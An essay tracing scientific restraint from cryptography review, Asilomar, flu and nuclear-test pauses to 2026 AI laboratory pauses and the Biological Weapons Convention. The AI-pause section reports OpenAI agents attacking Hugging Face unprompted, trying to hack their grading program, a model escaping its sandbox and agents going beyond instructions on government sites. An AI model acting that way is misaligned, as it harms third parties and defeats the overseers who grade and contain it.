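*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that by 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers to the NSA for review, a respectable number for a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA objected to two and reached an agreement with the authors both times. It still worried about a "blockbuster" paper from somebody who had never agreed to review, and the number of such people was growing.

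Davida's main fear, a compulsory scheme, did not come true. A panel of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM 1994) found that the review was still running, that some authors had chosen not to publish at the NSA's request, and that academics did not feel imposed upon. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) also describes the review as still in effect, but cites the ACM panel as its source. Inman recalled that the review lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The panel's and Inman's accounts could both be true if the procedure formally remained in place while a shrinking share of the field used it.

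The scheme faded mainly because cryptography stopped being a small academic subject. Banks and software companies needed it, and their engineers had no reason to ask the NSA for permission. Inman's view also changed, as foreign governments adopted strong codes more slowly than he had feared and thieves stole defence designs from poorly protected American computers. He now says he would have asked how quickly researchers could make good encryption available. By the 1990s the dispute had moved from papers to products, and to whether companies should build police access into them.

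### The bird flu papers

In late 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had papers on H5N1 bird flu awaiting publication in *Science* and *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, feared that the details could help someone cause a pandemic. In December it asked the authors and journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods.

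The journals held back the papers, but their editors wanted health officials and scientists with a legitimate need to get the full versions. Nobody found a workable way to do this. Someone would have had to choose the recipients, perhaps hundreds in many countries, and trust them all to keep the text private. Countries that had supplied virus samples for research also expected to share in the results. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

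At the end of March the board considered revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers were less dangerous than the originals had seemed and would be useful for spotting threats in wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce that result. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence, which he did under protest. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

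The board had given advice and then withdrawn it, so nobody broke a promise. Its request came late, after Fouchier had described his findings at a conference in September 2011 and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. Flu researchers' own commitment that winter was to pause their experiments. Governments that want to keep such findings secret have more control when they decide what to fund than after scientists have a result they want credit for.

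### From GPT-2 to closed laboratories

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It published a small version at once and larger ones in May and August. In a staged release like this, the developer watches for misuse between steps. In August two graduate students released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained from OpenAI's published description using about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

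Critics called the delay a publicity stunt, and supporters called it practice for more dangerous systems. The delay gave outside researchers some months to study how to detect machine-written text. But OpenAI had no agreement with anyone else, so it could control only when its own model came out.

Four years later, OpenAI withheld much more. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training data, and the computing power used. OpenAI cited both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

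In 2026 the leading American laboratories still keep secret the weights of their best models (the learned numbers that make a model work) and most details of how they train them. They hide their training methods from one another as carefully as from anyone abroad, while selling use of the finished models to millions of customers. Safety, commerce and rivalry with China all give them reasons for secrecy. But a laboratory that cared only about safety would hide what helps people do harm and share the rest, including much that competitors could copy, and one that cared only about China would share freely with American firms.

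Commercial motives best explain that pattern, as well as the behaviour of companies trying to catch up, such as the Chinese firm behind Qwen, which give away weights to win users. Safety still explains some of the secrecy, because a developer cannot recall public weights and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. But a company whose secrecy protects both the public and its profits has not yet had to choose between them. Its secrecy would be much better evidence of concern for safety if it continued after openness became more profitable.

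### Does war strengthen this kind of restraint?

Most commitments that scientists make put them in conflict with their own government during a war. A promise to keep results from the enemy should instead grow stronger, because the government wants the same thing and can back the promise with money, laws and prison sentences.

War seems to have helped physicists agree to withhold fission results. Much the same people failed to agree on secrecy in the spring of 1939 and succeeded in the summer of 1940, and the main change was the war in Europe. The NSA also wanted secrecy, for cryptography research, but had no war to help it. Congress gave priority to trade, the Justice Department had doubts about the law, and the agency had to settle for a voluntary scheme. With bird flu, American officials were worried about terrorists and accidents, and the request for secrecy lasted about three months.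 These are only a few cases, and the physicists of 1940 had other advantages, notably a small field with few journals.

War strengthened the secrecy but did not restrain the work, which sped up. The scientists also lost control of the secrets. Szilard had campaigned for secrecy to keep the bomb from Hitler, but by 1945 officials were using it to hide his petition, as they had hidden Rotblat's reasons for leaving. An AI company that guards its models in wartime could likewise keep them from the enemy while its own government uses them for purposes the company had once ruled out, on networks it cannot see.

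## Temporary pauses in research

In a pause, researchers temporarily stop the work itself and say publicly that they have done so. Every pause has a start, a scope (which experiments or training runs must stop), an end condition and an enforcer who can penalise people who carry on. The end condition distinguishes a pause from a ban, which lasts until somebody repeals it. The end condition can be a date, an event such as a conference, or a judgement that the work has become safe enough. A judgement is the easiest to bend, particularly when the people making it are waiting to resume.

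Laboratories often postpone projects for ordinary business reasons, and these delays can look just like pauses. A delay is a pause only if the work would have gone ahead had nobody worried about its dangers. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to stop taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan was a business delay, because the company was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that in the same period its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary safety stop with rival laboratories, which would have been a pause.

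### Gene splicing, 1974–76

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer worked out a simple way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do experiments like Berg's.

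In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and linking the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution in splicing ordinary animal genes into bacteria. The deferral was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. The group also called for an international meeting early the next year.

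About 150 people, among them Soviet scientists and more than a dozen journalists, attended that meeting at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they might be sued if an experiment made someone ill. The next day the scientists voted, with few against, to replace the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. The scientists agreed to keep deferring a few of the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned this scheme into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

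No breach of the 1974 pause came to light. The scientists who asked for it were the ones best placed to do the experiments, so they were restricting their own research. Newcomers needed materials from them, and Cohen sent the DNA ring he used for copying genes only to colleagues who agreed not to use it for the hazardous work. The pause was narrow enough to leave biologists plenty to do, and they could expect a decision within months. Nobody was making money from the technique yet. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company to use it, in April 1976.

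Commercial and scientific competition soon tested the guidelines. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and started again with an approved carrier. The university did not tell the public, and the episode came out only that autumn.

The organisers of Asilomar had left weapons off the agenda to concentrate on accidents. This made agreement easier because no government had a military reason to object. The pause therefore never faced the argument that a rival state would continue the work, although the Soviet Union was by then secretly applying the new genetics to weapons. The letter had asked scientists to defer making bacteria with added toxins or antibiotic resistance, which are the kinds a weapons designer would want. Asilomar is good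 evidence that scientists can restrain one another to prevent accidents, but it provides almost no evidence about what they can do when a state wants the dangerous result.

### Influenza, from 2012

On 20 January 2012, during the dispute over publishing the H5N1 bird flu papers, Ron Fouchier, Yoshihiro Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause. They agreed not to make the virus more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the strains that already spread between ferrets. The pause lasted a year. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they said work should resume only in countries whose governments had settled the conditions for it. The US government had not, so scientists with American funding had to wait longer.

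In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. Earlier that year, American laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up in a government storeroom. Officials halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such proposals.

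President Trump ordered another pause on 5 May 2025, covering a wider range of pathogens. It was to last until the White House science office issued a new policy, which the order required within 120 days. The deadline passed in September without a new policy.

| Pause | Who had to stop | End condition | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pause, 2012–13 | The signatories | 60 days at first, then rules set by governments | Nobody except colleagues |
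| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Holders of federal grants | A new federal review procedure | The agencies that paid for the work |
| Executive order, 2025 | Holders of federal grants | A new federal policy | The same agencies, which can bar violators from grants for up to five years |

The penalties grew, but the American pauses still depended on control of funding, so a laboratory with private or foreign funds could carry on. The researchers' own pause had no penalty, but it crossed borders because most of the leading groups had signed it, including some in China. Fouchier and Kawaoka also gave up little by pausing, since they had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm. In all three cases the promised end date slipped or the end condition took years to meet, which gives people who fear that a temporary pause will become indefinite a reasonable argument against agreeing to the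 next one.

### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

Biologists could pause without asking an army. Nuclear testing is a harder case, because the parties were rival states and no treaty bound them.

Fermi and Rabi had argued briefly in 1949 that countries could detect one another's tests from far away, and by 1958 scientists were making that case in detail. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and concluded that about 170 control posts on land and ten ships could identify most explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October, and to renew the suspension if the talks made progress. Britain joined him. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped too.

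The scientific case soon weakened. American underground tests that October showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb set off in a huge underground cavity could produce a signal up to 300 times weaker, so a Hiroshima-sized explosion might look like one of about 50 tons. Hans Bethe, who strongly favoured a test ban, checked the theory, found it correct and had to present it to the Soviet delegation.

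The pause in nuclear testing lasted longer than its original terms required. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, promising only to announce it beforehand. The Soviet government had said that it would not test unless the Western powers did. The pause continued even after France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960 and the Soviet Union captured an American spy-plane pilot that May. From January 1960, however, Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 tiny experiments, each releasing less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, to make sure that weapons would not go off by accident. American officials decided among themselves that these did not count as nuclear tests.

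In July 1961, as the Berlin crisis grew, Nikita Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists that nuclear testing would resume. Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev scolded him for it in front of the other guests at dinner. The Soviet government announced the decision at the end of August and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

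By the definitions used here, the Soviet Union withdrew its commitment, because it announced the end before testing. It made the announcement at the last moment, after weeks of secret preparation. Its excuse was weak but not absurd, since France was an ally of the United States. And the United States had released itself from any fixed commitment twenty months earlier.

American instruments detected the Soviet tests at once, as Fermi and Rabi would have expected, so poor verification did not end the pause in nuclear testing. But nobody could detect the preparations, which gave the side that planned to resume a head start of several months. Even so, three nuclear powers had gone almost three years without a full test, bound only by parallel statements. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were easy to detect, but still allowed underground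 tests, which were harder to detect.

### The six months that nobody took

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not adopt it themselves. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no laboratory observed the pause.

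The letter resembled Berg's in form, but most of its signatories were not training such systems and so were advising others to stop. Elon Musk, a prominent signatory, had incorporated his own AI company that same month. Altman criticised the letter, and when he said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, he was describing the company's existing schedule rather than complying.

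Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the proposal made little sense when it appeared. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. His objection is reasonable for laboratory research, but he also argues that slowing down in 2026 would give the public time to decide how AI should be used, and people could also have used extra time for that in 2023.

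### The AI pauses of 2026

Laboratories began to pause research in 2026 after their own systems alarmed them. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one had given them that target. They also tried to hack the program grading their work. OpenAI halted development. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI gave another reason in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that it rated "Critical".

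OpenAI stopped again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pauses were real and OpenAI gave a reason for them, but it alone decided whether it was confident enough to resume.

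Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down two weeks earlier. He argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that this process could exceed anyone's ability to control it. He also warned that with six to twelve more months of progress, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating limits among companies in democratic countries, then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He noted that some coordination between competitors would be legally difficult and would need government support.

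On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had already begun a pause of its own. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress fell short, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed laws that would let the government block dangerous training runs.

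Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this wait at 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic's six-week halt to pretraining was a genuine pause or a business delay. In a reply to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and was moving its computing power to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another reader thought an employee would expose a sham. Anthropic announced the halt after it had started, so nobody outside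 could compare it with a published schedule. The evaluators now working inside the company could settle the question if they reported on it. Investors were not alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day.

### How much time the delay buys

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

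The figures differ so much because they measure different things. Anthropic delayed one training run while its researchers kept looking for better methods. A model that starts training in January can use whatever they discover in the meantime, which recovers most of the lost time. The 14-day wait is shorter, but it would recur with each new frontier model, and it slows the research itself. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

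These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and nobody can check them yet, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A pause that stops only the most visible step while the research continues will usually gain less time than its length suggests. It can still be useful if the company uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal.

Another weakness is the question of who would enforce a pause. In September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that the man proposing a slower race was also leading it. Amodei partly addressed this concern in his November essay by calling for an agency that could stop a training run. OpenAI published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on AI capabilities, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observed that it named no government role and no means of enforcement.

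### China and the case against a full stop

Leavy, who thinks pacing helps China, called slowing down "painful self-sabotage". Leavy also argued that the plan would cripple American downloadable models, because their makers can't recall them if something goes wrong. In September, soon after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and meant to keep its lead.

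A large lead is an odd reason to refuse to slow down. In 1945 James Franck's committee drew the opposite conclusion from the American lead in atomic weapons, and Amodei's reply is similar. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills in Congress to tighten controls on chips. He puts the lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, so a six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of it if China kept moving and the lost time were not made up. If the AI Futures Project is right, the real loss is a few days. A Chinese theft of the weights would do the United States far more harm, so a delay spent guarding them may protect the lead.

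Amodei nevertheless rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, such as cures for disease, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, which is a looser commitment than the company's earlier written promise to halt.

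Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. The test moratorium gives this some support, since rivals stopped for years without a treaty. But a training run is harder to detect than a bomb test, because from outside it can look like any other work in a data centre. Any deal would also have to benefit China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept one that keeps it permanently in second place, which is a problem for Amodei, who wants both to coordinate with Beijing and to maintain export controls.

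Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to make very capable AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than any American lead. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the six to twelve months by which he thinks American companies lead, so on his own figures the United States could not take the time he wants without slowing China down or persuading it to slow down too.

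## A treaty without inspection: biological weapons

In 1972, after years of campaigning by scientists, biological weapons became the first weapons of mass destruction that states agreed to give up entirely. A scientist who objects to a weapon binds nobody else. A government that renounces one binds everyone it employs or funds, but a later government can reverse the decision. A treaty also binds later governments and other countries, but a state can sign it and order its scientists to keep developing the weapon in secret, as the Soviet Union did for almost twenty years.

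### The wartime programmes

Britain began work on biological weapons in 1940 and the United States in 1942, and both justified the work mainly by fear of a German programme. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported in February 1942 that such weapons were feasible, and in 1943 the army opened a research centre at Camp Detrick in Maryland. Winston Churchill ordered half a million anthrax bombs from the United States in 1944, but the war ended before the American factory had made any.

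The Alsos mission, which investigated German atomic research, also looked for German biological weapons and found very little. Hitler had forbidden work on offensive biological weapons, and the few scientists who pursued it anyway produced no weapon. The Soviet Union, by then an ally, did have a programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates it to about 1928. Ten years later the Soviet defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, said publicly that his country was "fully prepared" to use such weapons if its enemies did, which his colleagues considered a gross indiscretion.

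Japan's programme was by far the worst. Army doctors under Shiro Ishii killed thousands of prisoners in experiments in occupied Manchuria and spread disease in Chinese towns. After the war, American officials let Ishii and his colleagues escape prosecution in return for their results, which the Americans then used. A Camp Detrick scientist who collected the results in 1947 noted that American laboratories could not have obtained them because of scruples about human experiments.

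Theodor Rosebury, a bacteriologist at Columbia University, helped persuade the US government to take biological weapons seriously. In 1942 he and a colleague, Elvin Kabat, wrote a long survey of the diseases an enemy might use and gave it to officials. He then worked at Camp Detrick until the war ended. In 1949 he published *Peace or Pestilence*, which warned the public about the weapons he had helped to study. He later recalled that scientists at the camp had discussed the ethics of their work and settled the question much as the physicists at Los Alamos had. He compared the work to fighting a fire, where you have to risk getting dirty. Rosebury had never sworn off such work, so he broke no red line, but he didn't tell the public what was wrong with it until after the war.

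### Nixon gives up the weapons

In the summer of 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, consulted for the government's new arms control agency. On a visit to Fort Detrick, he asked why the army was making anthrax there. The colonel showing him around replied that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson tells the story in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94. He thought the colonel had given the best possible reason to stop, because the United States was one of the few countries that could afford nuclear weapons and had no interest in inventing a cheap substitute that anyone could copy.

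He argued that American research was the likeliest source of a rival's weapon, so rivalry with other states was a reason against the research. Because this argument appealed to self-interest, it could persuade officials who were unmoved by moral arguments.

Scientists also campaigned in public. By December 1966 Meselson and another Harvard professor, John Edsall, had collected more than 5,000 signatures for a letter to President Johnson, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (1966). The letter asked Johnson to end the American use of tear gas and crop-destroying herbicides in Vietnam, and to declare that the United States would never be the first to use chemical or biological weapons. Johnson did not take this advice. The subject became more embarrassing for the government in 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah, apparently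 from nerve gas.

Richard Nixon won the presidency that November and chose Henry Kissinger as his national security adviser. Kissinger and Meselson had worked in neighbouring buildings at Harvard and knew each other from lunches there. When they met by chance at Boston airport, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

The administration began a formal review in May 1969. The military had little enthusiasm for biological weapons, because commanders want to know what a weapon will do before they use it, and nobody could confidently predict how most diseases would affect an enemy army. The army had good figures for one disease, because hundreds of Seventh-day Adventists, whose faith forbade them to kill, had volunteered to be infected and then cured. Meselson says the air force still did not want to use that disease as a weapon. The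 Joint Chiefs of Staff, however, disliked giving up any option.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and confine its research to defence. He also promised never to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first, but his administration did not count tear gas or herbicides among these, so American forces could keep using both in Vietnam. His generals hardly wanted the biological weapons, and he badly needed to look like a peacemaker at the time. He also had nuclear weapons to deter anyone else from using biological weapons.

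Nixon's announcement left open the question of toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes synthesize. The Joint Chiefs wanted to class them as chemical weapons and keep the option of using them, while the State Department wanted to give them up. In January 1970, *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson, 1970) urged Kissinger to group them with biological weapons. The paper used a line from a Washington Post editorial asking how the president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". Nixon renounced toxins that February, and Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on the president's credibility had mattered to him.

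Statecraft's introduction says that Nixon ended toxin research because of Meselson. But in a letter to the historian Niall Ferguson, Meselson (2010) described himself as "on the periphery" and gave much of the credit to Kissinger, because Kissinger had made every agency argue both for and against each option. The letter is probably more accurate about the main decision, while the case for Meselson's influence is stronger on toxins. Meselson was opposing a weapon with few supporters, which was easier than the task of Oppenheimer's committee in 1949, when it advised against a bomb that powerful people in the military and Congress were demanding.

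### What the Convention forbids

Britain, which no longer had biological weapons, proposed a separate treaty against them in 1969. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but changed its position in 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Soviet Union and the United States then worked out the final wording. States began to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

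Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins whose type or quantity has no peaceful or protective justification. They also promise not to have weapons or equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Each member must forbid the same things within its own territory, which is how the treaty applies to individual scientists. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of such weapons in war.

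The ban therefore depends on purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous germ to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon, and the two kinds of work can look alike from outside. The Convention also doesn't cover research, though the British draft did. A member can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

The Convention provides for no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other four permanent members, could veto an investigation. This seemed tolerable to the United States, which had already decided to give up its weapons regardless of who else signed. But the treaty also gave its members a reason to stop worrying about each other's weapons, without giving them a way to check whether everyone was complying.

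### A weapons programme under civilian cover

Sometime between 1969 and 1971, Soviet leaders decided on a large new biological weapons programme. Their documents are still secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists in the civilian part of the programme, who were not present when the leaders made their decisions.

Zilinskas and his co-author found near agreement among former weapons scientists that Yuri Ovchinnikov had done the most to win political support. Ovchinnikov was a biochemist who became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Ovchinnikov wanted it to catch up. As a scientific adviser to the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, he had access to the people who controlled funding, and he argued that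 the Americans would probably turn the new genetics into weapons. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine.

Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who later defected, said that Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum modelled on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. Pasechnik had only heard about it from friends. He dated the physicist's appeal to 1938, when almost nobody knew of nuclear fission, so at least the date is probably wrong.

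Ovchinnikov needed a military ally and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, a doctor who had run the existing programme since the 1950s. Some officials in the defence ministry thought biological weapons were pointless now that the country had so many nuclear ones. Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Smirnov probably replied that the Americans had only hidden their programme.

A top-secret order in 1971 created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company. In the same year, the Soviet government stopped opposing a separate treaty on biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories working under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The government kept the programme even more secret than its nuclear weapons because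 the treaty was about to make it illegal.

A state preparing for war usually approaches scientists, but Ovchinnikov approached the state and proposed the work himself. Several people who knew the programme thought he had no real interest in weapons and mainly wanted influence and money to distribute. A norm that relies on scientists to resist their governments is little use if leading scientists have more to gain by proposing weapons work.

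### The rival-state argument in reverse

In briefings, the KGB told scientists who joined the Soviet programme that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some of the scientists found this a crude appeal to patriotism, but they had little way of checking the claim.

The claim was false, and the Americans had tried to show it. They let journalists watch them destroy their stocks, and in August 1972 they showed the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, laboratories at Fort Detrick that were being converted to cancer research. He complained that the visit was superficial. By then the Soviet account had changed to fit the evidence. In the new version, the army had closed its laboratories but passed the work to universities and private companies, which no tour of Fort Detrick could disprove.

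Soviet officers also misread what Americans published. In 1970 an American army journal printed a speculative article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet readers took it for American policy, because a Soviet military journal would have been very unlikely to print such an idea without official approval.

American intelligence made this worse by feeding the Soviets false stories that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether the deceivers had been too clever. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write in their history of the Soviet programme that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax production (quoted in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012).

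That is possible, but the false stories cannot be mostly to blame. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence had access to raw reports and must have known that the Americans had stopped. Ovchinnikov wanted money for biology and Smirnov wanted to save his programme, so both needed an American threat. The intelligence services habitually exaggerated such threats to help the generals get funding. The first premise of the rival-state argument, that the rival is trying to build the weapon, was wrong, and the people best placed to correct it had reasons not to.

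### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. A military biological laboratory stood nearby. In March 1980 the US government asked for an explanation, as the Convention allowed, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Convention gave the US no right to inspect the site.

The meat story lasted for more than a decade, partly because some Western scientists believed it. Meselson found it plausible when the CIA consulted him in 1980, and in 1988 he helped bring Soviet doctors to the United States to present it. His mistake was understandable, since anthrax occurs naturally in the region and the doctors described real patients. But he had also spent years working for the treaty the Soviet Union was accused of breaking.

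Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and gave a first-hand account of the programme. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it privately, and another senior scientist defected in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it. He also acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the Convention, and ordered it to stop.

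Meselson, who had helped to spread the false explanation, then led a team to the city to investigate. In 1994 the team published results that refuted that explanation. Most of the victims they could trace had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, and 2 April was the only likely day on which the wind had blown in that direction.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The arrangement broke down within a few years without opening Russia's main military biological institutes. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

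### Where defence ends

Because the Convention allows defensive work, people can dispute the purpose of almost any secret laboratory. US spending on biological defence rose sharply under President Reagan. Wald's *Are We Gearing up for Biological Warfare?* puts the increase at a factor of five between 1981 and 1987. The Committee for Responsible Genetics (1985), a group of scientists and campaigners, objected to a planned army facility in Utah for testing defences, fearing it could set off a biological arms race. The committee was right that such work can alarm a suspicious rival, but the Soviet Union, the rival it had in mind, was already developing biological weapons.

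The group, which later called itself a council, then helped to organise a pledge not to take part knowingly in research or teaching that would further the development of chemical or biological weapons. By October 1989 more than 800 American biologists and chemists had signed. The organisers planned to present the signatures and call for better verification at a conference on the Convention in 1991.

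The word "knowingly" left each signer to judge which work the pledge ruled out. One biologist could take army money for a vaccine in good faith, while another signer might think the same grant helped a weapons programme. The pledge had no penalty and nobody to settle such disagreements.

In 1995 members of the Convention began negotiating a protocol that would provide for declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and the US biodefence programme. The Soviet Union had hidden weapons work inside dozens of civilian institutes and could probably have prepared them for visits, which supports the first objection. But inspections can be useful even when they find no weapons, because a government that has to explain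 locked buildings and missing records may have more trouble giving a consistent account.

Meselson blames the drug industry's trade association, which he says did not ask the companies' chief executives before opposing visits. Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug company Merck until 1994, told him that the industry would "welcome verification" because its valuable secrets were in its research laboratories, not its factories. Vagelos spoke for himself, and only after the American withdrawal, so this is weak evidence of what the industry as a whole would have accepted. Blaming the trade association also leaves out the government's wish to protect its own secrets.

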